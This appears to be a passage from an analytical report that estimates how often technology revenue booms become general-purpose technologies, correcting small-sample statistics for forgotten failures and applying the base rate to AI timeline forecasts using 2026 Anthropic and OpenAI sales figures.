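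The outcomes follow the broad definition, which requires most of the economy to use a technology. They are this report's own judgements, whereas a proper study would need independent coders. Video games are the least obvious of the four cases. The first console makers suffered badly, but people kept playing and games later became a huge business, so this report classes the technology as having settled into entertainment rather than collapsed. Both outcomes count as failures to become a general-purpose technology.

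All four booms began more than 40 years ago, so their outcome windows have closed.

### The 17 candidates without usable figures

Seventeen technologies drop out for want of a sales figure that could settle whether they pass:

- **Before 1970:** bicycles, electric light and power, motor cars, broadcast radio, television, mainframe computers and civilian nuclear reactors.
- **From the 1970s to the 1990s:** pocket calculators, expert systems (programs that applied specialists' rules) and the Lisp machines built to run them, video recorders, mobile phones and internet services.
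- **Since 2000:** satellite navigation devices, solar panels, 3D televisions, big-data software and cloud computing.

Many of the missing figures must exist in trade statistics and company accounts, so a researcher with more time could restore most of these cases.

Bicycles came close to qualifying. *Bicycles on the Wane*, a newspaper article based on census figures, reports that the American bicycle business shrank by 65% between 1900 and 1905 and that the number of wage earners fell by 81%. Without a dollar value, those percentages do not show how large the boom was. The obvious place to look for one is the special report on bicycles in the U.S. Census Bureau's *1900 Census*.

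Mainframe computers have the opposite problem, because the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis series on final sales of computers starts in 1978, after the likely boom of the 1950s or 1960s. Sales that year were $11.7 billion, about 0.5% of GDP, and nearly all of that was for machines larger than personal computers.

Mainframes and bicycles are both left out, though each surely boomed at some point. Giving only mainframes, the famous success, the benefit of the doubt would bring back survivorship bias. Admitting both would change the count from two successes in four cases to three in six, which leaves the raw rate at 50%.

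Dropping so many cases could still have distorted the result. A rough check is to assume that all 21 technologies passed the entry rule. Seven or eight look general-purpose on reputation alone: railways, electricity, motor cars, mainframes, personal computers, mobile phones, internet services and perhaps cloud computing. The raw rate would then be 33% to 38%, which is below 50% but still far too high, because the longer list also came from memory.

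### What two successes in four can show

Two successes in four cases make 50%, but four cases are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, just as two heads in four tosses are too few to show that a coin is fair. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of samples.

The formula most textbooks give for the range around an observed rate works badly for small samples. It takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. For two successes in four, the range is 1% to 99%. For two successes in two, it is 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that two cases can prove booms never fail.

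Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the formula is unreliable even for larger samples. When the true rate is 50%, its intervals capture that rate 95.1% of the time with 17 cases but only 90.4% with 18. The drop can be much larger for rare outcomes. When the true rate is 0.5%, the intervals capture it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% with 592.

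For samples of up to 40 cases, Brown and colleagues recommend either of two better methods. One of them uses the Jeffreys prior, which in practice means adding half a success and half a failure to the data. With k successes in n cases, the estimated rate is:

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The full method describes the unknown rate with a beta probability distribution. Its two parameters are the number of successes plus a half and the number of failures plus a half. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves the 95% interval. For two successes in four cases, the estimate is 2.5/5, or 50%, and the interval runs from 12% to 88%.

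Adding the halves smooths the estimate, which matters most when one of the counts is zero. If none of ten booms had succeeded, the raw rate would be 0%, even though ten failures wouldn't show that success was impossible. The smoothed rate would be 0.5/11, or about 5%, with an interval from 0% to 22%.

Brown and colleagues also offer a more cautious upper limit for a count of zero, because the standard Jeffreys limit is a little too low there. This cautious limit is the success rate p at which ten failures in a row would have only a 2.5% chance. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025 gives 31%.

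More cases narrow the interval, but slowly. These samples all have an observed success rate of 10%:

| Successes | Booms | 95% Jeffreys interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1% to 38% |
| 2 | 20 | 2% to 28% |
| 3 | 30 | 3% to 24% |
| 8 | 80 | 5% to 18% |

The last row is the invented example used throughout this report. Even with 80 complete histories, a researcher could not tell a rate of 1 in 18 from 1 in 6.

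These intervals account for random sampling error alone. They are valid only if every boom was equally likely to be in the sample, which is not true of a list made from memory.

### Correcting for forgotten failures

The correction depends on how many times more likely a successful boom was to get onto the list than a forgettable failure. This estimate uses ten, so CB radio and video games each stand for ten failed booms, nine of which were forgotten.

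With the half counts included, there are 2.5 successes and 2.5 failures. Multiplying the failures by ten gives 25, so the corrected rate is:

2.5 / (2.5 + 25) = 9%

The same correction applies to both ends of the interval. At the lower end, 12% of listed booms succeed and 88% fail. Counting each failure ten times cuts the success rate to 1.4%. The upper end falls from 88% to 42%.

| How many failures each listed failure stands for | Success rate | 95% interval |
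| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no correction) | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| 5 | 17% | 3% to 59% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% to 42% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.7% to 26% |

Nobody has measured this correction factor, so ten is a judgement. As a rough comparison, about 4% of the 46 products Gort and Klepper studied might count as general-purpose. A factor of 22 would bring the estimate down to that level. But products with revenue booms should become general-purpose more often than ordinary products, so the right factor is probably below 22.

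The factor is probably still well above one or two, because quiet failures are much easier to forget than spectacular ones like CB radio and video games.

The longer list gives a similar answer. If all 21 candidates had passed the entry rule, with seven or eight successes, a factor of ten would put the corrected rate at 5% or 6%, which is lower than 9% but well within the interval. Some candidates, such as Lisp machines, may never have sold enough to count as booms, and removing them would raise the rate.

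### Twelve versions of the rate

Two entry rules, two definitions of success and three treatments of undecided cases give 12 combinations. All 12 rates below use a correction factor of ten.

The factor should apply only to failures that people might have forgotten. Railways are a failure under the narrow definition, which requires many different uses, but nobody would have left them off the list. Blockchains are also too well known at the moment to overlook. So if either counts as a failure, it counts once.

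The formula becomes:

(k + 0.5) / (k + 0.5 + 10(f + 0.5) + g)

Here k is the number of successes, f the number of forgettable failures and g the number of unforgettable ones. In the top-left cell of the table, railways and personal computers count as successes, CB radio and video games as forgettable failures, and blockchains as an unforgettable failure. That gives 2.5/(2.5 + 25 + 1), or 8.8%.

| Entry rule | Definition of success | Undecided cases fail | Undecided cases dropped | Undecided cases succeed |
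| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales of 0.01% of GDP | Broad | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Sales of 0.01% of GDP | Narrow | 5.3% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| Sales of 0.1% of GDP | Broad | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Sales of 0.1% of GDP | Narrow | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The entry rule changes the rate in the table the most. With undecided cases excluded, raising the threshold multiplies the rate by 3.7 under either definition. Using the narrow definition instead of the broad one cuts the rate by 40%, because railways no longer count as a success. The treatment of undecided cases matters least, because only one undecided boom passes the lower threshold and none passes the higher one.

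The correction for forgotten failures, which is not in the table, changes the estimate even more. Without it, the main estimate would be 50% instead of 9%. It is also the hardest choice to defend with evidence, so a researcher with limited time should look for failures before refining the definition of success.

The rates for the strict rule deserve little trust. Only railways and personal computers pass it, and both are successes under the broad definition, so the raw rate is 100% and there are no failures to multiply by ten. The corrected rate is 33% only because half a failure was added, which the correction turns into five. Its 95% interval runs from 5% to 100%.

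A factor of ten may also be too large for booms of that size, since a product with sales worth 0.1% of GDP is hard to forget. With a factor of three, the rate would be 63%.

One doubtful sales figure has a similar effect. Video games reached $3.2 billion in 1983, when the strict threshold was about $3.6 billion. If the true figure had been an eighth higher, video games would have met the threshold, and the rate under the broad definition would have fallen from 33% to 14%. Estimates of sales in a young industry can easily be wrong by that much.

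Blockchains could also enter under the strict rule if Americans' total spending on crypto services in some year was about three times Coinbase's 2021 revenue, which seems unlikely. Including them would change the estimate under the broad definition from a single figure of 33% to a range of 29% to 41%.

We could use the 8% probability of success from the previous section for blockchains instead of labeling them a success or a failure. Blockchains would then add 0.08 of a success and 0.92 of a failure, and the main estimate would stay at 9.1%. This does not confirm the estimate, because the 8% was based on an assumed success rate of 10%.

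### Booms that share a technology

The intervals also rely on the assumption that the booms are independent. Personal computers and video games were not, because both depended on the microprocessor, which put a computer's central circuits on a single chip. *The Shaping of the Personal Computer* (Campbell-Kelly, 2014) explains that Intel developed the microprocessor between 1969 and 1971, and that it then took several years to reach a product ordinary consumers wanted. If the microprocessor had arrived ten years later, both booms would probably have come later too.

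Their outcomes were also connected. Console sales collapsed after 1983 partly because families were buying home computers, which could also play games. The success of one technology helped cause the failure of the other, so the sample does not contain four independent outcomes.

When related booms tend to succeed or fail together, the sample contains less information than its size suggests. Suppose that 20 booms belong to five families of four, and that the correlation between outcomes within a family is 0.5, halfway between no connection and identical outcomes. The effective number of cases is:

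20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8

The 3 is the number of other booms in each boom's family. If five of the 20 booms succeeded, the success rate would be 25%, with a Jeffreys interval from 10% to 46% if we ignored the connections between booms. Treating the sample as two successes in eight keeps the rate at 25% but widens the interval to between 6% and 59%.

Connections can also change the number of cases, because it is often unclear whether two related booms are really one. For example, personal computers boomed between 1978 and 1983, but computers as a whole did not. Final sales of all computers rose from $11.7 billion to $33.8 billion, according to U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis data. That is just short of tripling, and after adjusting for general inflation, sales only about doubled.

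A researcher who adjusted for computer prices instead of general prices could easily find a boom where this report's rule finds none. The price of computing power was falling fast, so the amount people bought grew much more than their spending did.

British railways raise the same question. Britain had three great railway manias, as Odlyzko points out, and investors fared very differently in them even though the technology was the same. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *This time is different* that the mania of the 1830s was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. After the much more famous mania of the 1840s, an index of railway shares fell by 64% between 1845 and 1849.

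The railway mania of the 1840s was a boom in construction more than in sales. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012) gives the length of track in service and the revenue per mile for each year. Their product, total revenue, rose from £7.3 million in 1844 to £15.3 million in 1851. The network tripled in length, but revenue only doubled because the new lines attracted less traffic than the old ones. The totals for the early years may be too high, since another estimate for 1845 is £6 million rather than £8.8 million. Even measured from the £4 million in 1842, revenue had grown about 2.8 times by 1847, still just short of tripling.

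The third mania was further from a revenue boom. According to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022), it added about as much track as the mania of the 1840s. But Britain already had more than 10,000 miles of railway by 1860, so the new track increased the network by less than half.

Counting each mania as a separate success would give four successes and two failures and raise the corrected rate from 9% to 15%. It would add no information about how often new technologies succeed, because the spread of railways through the British economy in the 1850s had already settled the outcome of the third mania.

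A researcher with a larger sample can allow for these connections by resampling whole families of technologies, so that personal computers and video games always enter the calculation together. This means drawing families from the sample at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the rate many times to see how much it varies.

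## What the base rate says about AI timelines

AI entered the sample of revenue booms in 2024 or 2025, so a 40-year outcome window would not close until the 2060s. People who forecast from AI companies' sales usually have much earlier dates in mind. Some expect that within a few years AI will change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

### AI sales at the end of 2026

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's booked sales rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and its *Anthropic revised S-1* gives quarterly sales of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. Sales grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B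 To $81B* reports that the company's run rate then rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later.

OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from unnamed people.

| Measure | Amount | Who gave the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, booked sales, third quarter | $16.96 billion | The company |
| Anthropic, run rate, end of October | $81 billion | The company |
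| OpenAI, booked sales, third quarter | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, run rate, end of September | Close to $50 billion | Its finance chief |
| OpenAI, run rate, late September | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, run rate, end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

The $70 billion comes from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and probably reflects Anthropic's broader way of counting sales. The November figure matters more for judging the trend. *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and August. According to Hindustan Times, it then stayed flat for two months and ended November nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, though The Standard notes that Reuters could not immediately verify that account.

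Together the two companies sold about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion annualized. That is about 0.09% of world GDP, using Mint's figure of $118 trillion. The total leaves out some of AI's value. For example, Epoch AI excludes Google's use of its own models in search from its revenue estimates, and notes that this internal revenue could be much larger than what Google DeepMind earns from outside customers.

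Forecasts from 2025 that sounded extravagant have held up well so far. OpenAI's plan to reach $145 billion in 2029 implied sales of about $16 billion in 2026, if growth was steady. The company seems to have sold that much in the second and third quarters alone. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that his company's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. Early in 2026 Epoch AI extrapolated both companies' growth and projected that Anthropic would pass OpenAI by the middle of the year, but warned that this was an aggressive way to forecast. Anthropic was ahead by the second quarter, though its accounting method widens the gap.

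None of these forecasts was about what AI would do to the rest of the economy.

### One boom, three questions

Whether AI will become a general-purpose technology is a separate question from whether it will become transformative, meaning that it changes the economy about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. When either might happen is a third question. Computers became a general-purpose technology without changing the economy as much as farming did, and someone could be sure that AI will be transformative while having no idea in which decade.

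The base rate bears on the first question, which is also the least disputed. Calvino and colleagues and Baily and colleagues both found that generative AI has the potential to be a general-purpose technology, and many economists would go further. For them, the 9% success rate for revenue booms mainly shows how much they rely on other evidence.

### Updating the base rate

The usual way to combine a base rate with evidence about one case is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds:

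odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the technology will succeed than if it will fail. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 6 gives odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

The invented sample of eight successes among 80 booms shows where a ratio of 6 could come from. Suppose six of the eight successes had regular users in most industries within two years of their boom, compared with nine of the 72 failures. The shares are 75% and 12.5%, so the ratio is 6. Of the 15 booms with this early spread, six (40%) succeeded.

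The 12.5% has to come from data on the failures. No one seems to have measured such a share for revenue booms, so anyone who applies a ratio to AI is estimating how forgotten products behaved.

The base rate matters just as much, because if it is very uncertain, even strong evidence leaves a wide range. The worked estimate of 9% had an interval from 1.4% to 42%. A likelihood ratio of 6 raises the central estimate to 37% and the ends of the interval to 8% and 81%.

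Early use across many unrelated industries would justify a large ratio for AI, because a fad or a specialised product rarely achieves it. So would inventions in other industries that could not work without AI. AI has some of this broad early use. Financial Express reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. But five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and the Census Bureau found that only about 17% of American firms were using any AI in March 2026. A ratio between 3 and 10 seems reasonable, which would put the probability between 25% and 53%.

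An economist who accepts the 10% base rate needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36 to be 80% sure that AI will be general-purpose. In the invented sample, that ratio could come from a trait shared by all eight successes and only two of the 72 failures. Falling prices or rapid improvement alone would not be enough, since many products that stayed in one industry also got cheaper and better.

### Counting growth twice

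Rapid sales growth should not change the probability at this stage, because AI was included in the sample on the basis of that growth. Sales at least tripled in every boom in the sample, whether it succeeded or failed, so the likelihood ratio for that fact is exactly 1. Someone who multiplies the odds by 3 because AI sales are soaring gets 18 to 9, or 67%, instead of 40%.

Growth far above the entry threshold could still be informative if successes grew faster than failures. The few cases with figures give little support for this. American imports of CB radios rose nineteenfold in three years, and the craze ended soon afterwards. Any likelihood ratio much above 1 for AI's exceptional growth is a guess until someone compares the fastest booms with the rest in a full sample.

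A less obvious mistake is to treat several signs of one thing as separate evidence. Companies that buy AI also hire people to use it, mention it to investors and appear in surveys of adoption. Suppose five such signs each have a ratio of 2. If they were independent given the outcome, the combined ratio would be 32 and the probability would rise from 10% to 78%. If all five reflected the same purchases, the combined ratio would still be 2 and the probability would rise only to 18%.

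### From general-purpose to transformative

The next step is to estimate what share of general-purpose technologies are transformative, and we have at most two examples. If we credit the agricultural revolution to the domestication of plants and the industrial revolution to steam, two of the 24 general-purpose technologies in *Economic Transformations* were transformative. Adding the usual half to the counts of transformative and non-transformative technologies gives 2.5/25, or 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 24%.

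That calculation gives too much credit to both the method and the technologies. The industrial revolution depended on cotton machinery, iron and the factory system as well as steam. People domesticated plants thousands of years before anyone kept sales records. Neither case shows how often a general-purpose technology that began with a revenue boom transforms the economy.

If we use the 10% anyway, the chance that AI becomes both general-purpose and transformative is 40% × 10%, or 4%. Someone who thinks AI will eventually do most human work might use 50% instead of 10%, which gives 20%. The two estimates differ only because of a disagreement about what AI will be able to do, which counting revenue booms can't settle.

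The third question needs a spread of dates. The three booms with rough dates took about 20, 25 and 40 years to reach wide use. If AI's boom began in 2025 and each of those lags is equally likely, the probabilities are:

| By the end of | Share of lags completed | If the next step has a 10% chance | If it has a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2045 | One third | 1.3% | 7% |
| 2050 | Two thirds | 2.7% | 13% |
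| 2065 | All | 4% | 20% |

The table puts the probability of transformative AI before 2045 at zero, which is far too confident. Three lags of 20 years or more cannot rule out a shorter one. The smoothing formula puts the share of lags under 20 years at 0.5/4, or one in eight. The table's later dates are unreliable too, because wide use comes before transformation, sometimes long before it.

The base rate gives little reason to expect a transformed economy by 2030, but it is also weak evidence against one. People who expect one that soon rely on other arguments, several of which start from revenue.

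### Extending the revenue curve

The simplest of these arguments comes from Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years and reached an annual run rate of about $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen expects the leading AI company to have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. If the tenfold growth continues, Anthropic will reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI should arrive between those dates. AGI has many definitions, and Larsen suggests using the point at which AI research would slow down more without the AI systems than without the people.

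He takes the argument seriously but doubts that the revenue growth will last. The company's computing capacity roughly triples in a year, so to grow revenue tenfold it must earn about three times as much from each unit of computing. In earlier years it could do this by devoting more of its computers to paying customers, but there is a limit to that.

Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, above the roughly $68 billion that the trend of tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have produced. But much of the growth came early in the year. Fortune gives a run rate of $47 billion in May, and growth from then to October was equivalent to about 3.7-fold a year. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the company warns its growth rate "may not be sustainable".

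When the curve reaches $10 trillion depends heavily on how growth slows. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies suggest that the growth rate falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Those companies were much smaller than Anthropic, so the last two rows below are only illustrations.

| Growth from $81 billion in October 2026 | Year in which revenue reaches $10 trillion |
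| --- | --- |
| Tenfold a year | 2028 |
| 3.7-fold a year | 2030 |
| 3.7-fold at first, with the growth rate falling by a third at each doubling | 2037 |
| 3.7-fold at first, with the growth rate falling by half at each doubling | About 2060 |

All four rows use the same sales figure, and the first three use growth rates someone could reasonably defend. People who disagree about future growth will therefore get different dates, and the method doesn't resolve their disagreement.

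Reaching the lower end of Larsen's range, $100 billion, does not require anything like AGI, since Walmart sells about $700 billion of goods a year. His defenders can answer that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have happened anyway, whereas AI companies sell something new. That is partly true, but AI companies also take revenue from search advertising and other software.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has described extrapolating the whole AI industry's revenue until it makes up most of the world economy, which gives a date in the early 2030s. He puts some weight on this method, but less than on the group's main model, which is based on AI's abilities and the speed of research.

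His colleague Eli Lifland is more doubtful. He points out that extrapolating OpenAI's revenue gives a different date from extrapolating the chipmaker Nvidia's, and that start-ups normally slow down as they grow. Replacing the straight line with a base rate for start-ups does not help. No start-up has grown to the size of the world economy, so the base rate would imply that AGI will never come, which nobody in the discussion believes.

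Supporters of the revenue method reply that sales are harder to game than test scores, and that the size of the world economy gives a clear endpoint. Both points are fair, and they make revenue a good measure of AI's progress, but a forecast also needs a reason to expect that progress to continue.

### A trend without a cause

Critics argue that a growth rate alone is no evidence about the distant future. Sales at the American sandwich chain Jersey Mike's rose from $2.7 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025, or about 16% a year. If that growth continued, sales would exceed the present size of the American economy in about 60 years. No one expects this to happen, because we know why sandwich sales will level off.

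They also think the argument is circular. If a company could earn $10 trillion a year only by building AGI, a forecast of $10 trillion already assumes AGI. Anyone who doubts that AGI is near will doubt the revenue forecast for the same reason, so the graph gives them no new reason to change their mind.

The reply is that AI revenue, unlike sandwich revenue, rises as the product becomes useful for more kinds of work, and there is no obvious kind of office work that AI could never do. The speed of growth also matters. Systems only slightly better than today's might earn trillions of dollars after a decade of building products around them, but they could hardly do so by 2029. Revenue of $10 trillion that soon would suggest that AI could already step into most professional jobs.

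The critics are right that today's revenue is weak evidence about AI timelines, but some possible future figures would be strong evidence, as the defenders claim. Suppose Anthropic has a 90% chance of passing $100 billion by early 2027 if AGI is close and a 75% chance if it is not. Passing that mark would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. But if the chance of reaching $1 trillion by the end of 2027 is 20% if AGI is close and 1% if it is not, reaching it would have a ratio of 20. These probabilities are invented, but the first milestone is clearly much less informative than the second. A revenue forecast becomes evidence only as the sales arrive, and only to the extent that rival explanations predicted lower sales.

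### Counting years of research instead of booms

Forecasters can also use reference classes to estimate AI timelines without revenue figures. In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked what probability someone should assign to AGI if they knew only how long researchers had been trying to build it and how often comparable efforts succeed. He called these estimates semi-informative priors because he deliberately left out most of what we know about AI.

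In the simplest version, each year since the field began in 1956 is one attempt. Davidson's reference classes included ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and famous mathematical conjectures. From these he judged that the chance of success in the first year was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as a central value. Each failed year then lowers the estimate for the next. If p is the chance in the first year, n the number of failed years and m the number of years ahead, the chance of success in those m years is:

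m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2020, AI had gone 64 years without success. Its chance of succeeding in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or about 4%. Other versions of the calculation count growth in research effort and computing power instead of calendar years. Davidson weighed the versions together and estimated a chance of about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

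His method estimates how long a research goal usually takes, so it can address timing directly, which a success rate for revenue booms cannot. Like that rate, it depends on a judgment about the reference class. Using 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 300 raises the estimate from 4% to 9%. It also ignores progress that falls short of the goal, so the calendar version counts the six years that produced ChatGPT and its successors as six more failures. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the same formula gives about 2.6% for the following ten years.

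Davidson intended his figure as a starting point, to be updated with other evidence. The revenue base rate deserves the same treatment.

### Does AI belong in the sample?

A more basic objection is that AI is too unusual for any count of past booms to apply. One version of it cites growth, since no company in Mauboussin and Callahan's records grew as fast as OpenAI planned to, and Anthropic has since grown even faster. Such growth does make the base rate less trustworthy, because the researcher is applying it at the edge of the data. But an extreme value on one measure is a poor reason to exclude AI from the class, just as the tallest patient in a medical trial can still learn something from the result.

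The other, more serious version is that AI may speed up its own development. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. The company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. According to Mint, the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

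Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use computers to design chips. But people still had to do the inventing, which limited how fast these technologies could improve. If AI could do the inventing as well, that limit would disappear, and the historical lags would be a poor guide to how quickly AI itself improves.

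It is hard to judge from the published figures whether this is happening. Code is only one input to research, so 45 times as much code does not mean that models improve 45 times as fast. Even with faster research, businesses would still need time to reorganise, as they did with electric motors. Someone who expects self-improving AI should raise the chance of the second step and shorten the lags, and say by how much. That is more useful than discarding the base rate, because others can then dispute the adjustment.

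Sceptics answer that every boom looked unique at the time. Railways were the first land transport faster than a horse, and the telephone was the first device to carry a voice between cities. The sceptics are right that novelty is not evidence of a transformation, since failures are novel too. But someone who dismissed every claim of uniqueness would also have dismissed the two transformations that did happen.

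The reference class problem underlies this dispute. AI belongs to many classes, and each gives a different rate. Of the 21 candidate technologies in the worked estimate, eight were forms of computing, including video games and pocket calculators. Three or four of the eight look general-purpose, which gives a rate of 38% to 50% before correcting for forgotten failures. A class of AI booms would contain only expert systems, if they sold enough to qualify. That single failure would give a smoothed rate of 25%, with an interval that covers almost every possible rate.

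Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that no serious theory of probability avoids the problem of choosing a reference class. The problem is most obvious when probability is defined as a frequency, because a single case has no frequency until someone chooses a group for it. But people who treat probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief also need to say which facts about the case should count. Extreme subjectivists, who accept any consistent set of beliefs, avoid the problem only by giving no advice on what to believe.

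Hájek concludes that probabilities are conditional from the start. The chance that AI becomes general-purpose therefore depends on which facts we condition on, such as that its sales boomed or that it is a form of computing. The 9% applies to technologies when we know only that their sales boomed. Some reference classes are still more useful than others. A narrow class fits AI better but has fewer cases, and a researcher should choose between classes before seeing which gives the preferred answer.

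Kokotajlo made a related complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). Psychologists introduced "outside view" to describe forecasts that start from how similar cases turned out instead of from the details of the case. People have since stretched the term to cover trend lines, loose analogies, deference to experts and suspicion of anything that sounds strange. They then credit all of these with the good record of forecasts that use proper reference classes. He recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method.

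His advice would improve arguments about AI revenue. Larsen's curve and a count of past booms could both be called the outside view, yet the curve points to AGI by 2028 and the count suggests that most booms lead to nothing major. The label is therefore no basis for choosing between them. A record of how well each method had predicted the fate of earlier technologies, including the forgotten ones, would help.

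### What a slump would show

A fall in AI share prices would show very little about any of the three questions. On its second day of trading, Anthropic's stock was down about 10%, close to its offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Within weeks it was 45% above the offering price, Hindustan Times reports. Investors were paying about 40 times the past year's sales, so a small change in their expectations for later years could move the price a lot even if customers kept buying as before.

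A slump in one company's revenue is only slightly more informative. OpenAI's run rate was flat in October, while Anthropic's rose by $10 billion. Some customers may have preferred another seller. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* mentions investors' worry about cheaper open-source rivals. If those rivals took most of the market, AI revenue could fall while AI spread faster.

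Price cuts can have the same effect across the industry. If the price of using AI halves and use grows by 60%, revenue falls by 20%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* describes OpenAI's recent price cuts as aggressive.

A fall in both revenue and use would be evidence against AI becoming a general-purpose technology. It might mean that investors had been paying for much of the boom. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109% in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026, in Russian), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. If prices had to rise to cover such costs and most customers left, the earlier sales would have been a poor sign of what AI was worth to them.

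Even then, the update should be moderate. Suppose that AI sales and use both fell by a third and stayed down for two years, and that the same had happened to three of the eight successes and 54 of the 72 failures in the invented sample. The likelihood ratio would be 37.5% divided by 75%, or one half. AI's probability of becoming a general-purpose technology would fall from 40% to 25%, still well above the base rate.

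A revenue slump would weaken the case for short timelines more than the case that AI will eventually transform the economy. An argument that extrapolates revenue growth to 2028 fails as soon as revenue falls below the trend, whatever happens later. A slump could also delay AI directly, because the companies depend on growing sales to pay for computing. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion and OpenAI about $750 billion, mostly on data centres and chips. If they had to cancel a large part of that, research would probably slow. AI could still transform the economy eventually, as railways kept spreading after their investors lost money, but it would happen later than short timelines predict.
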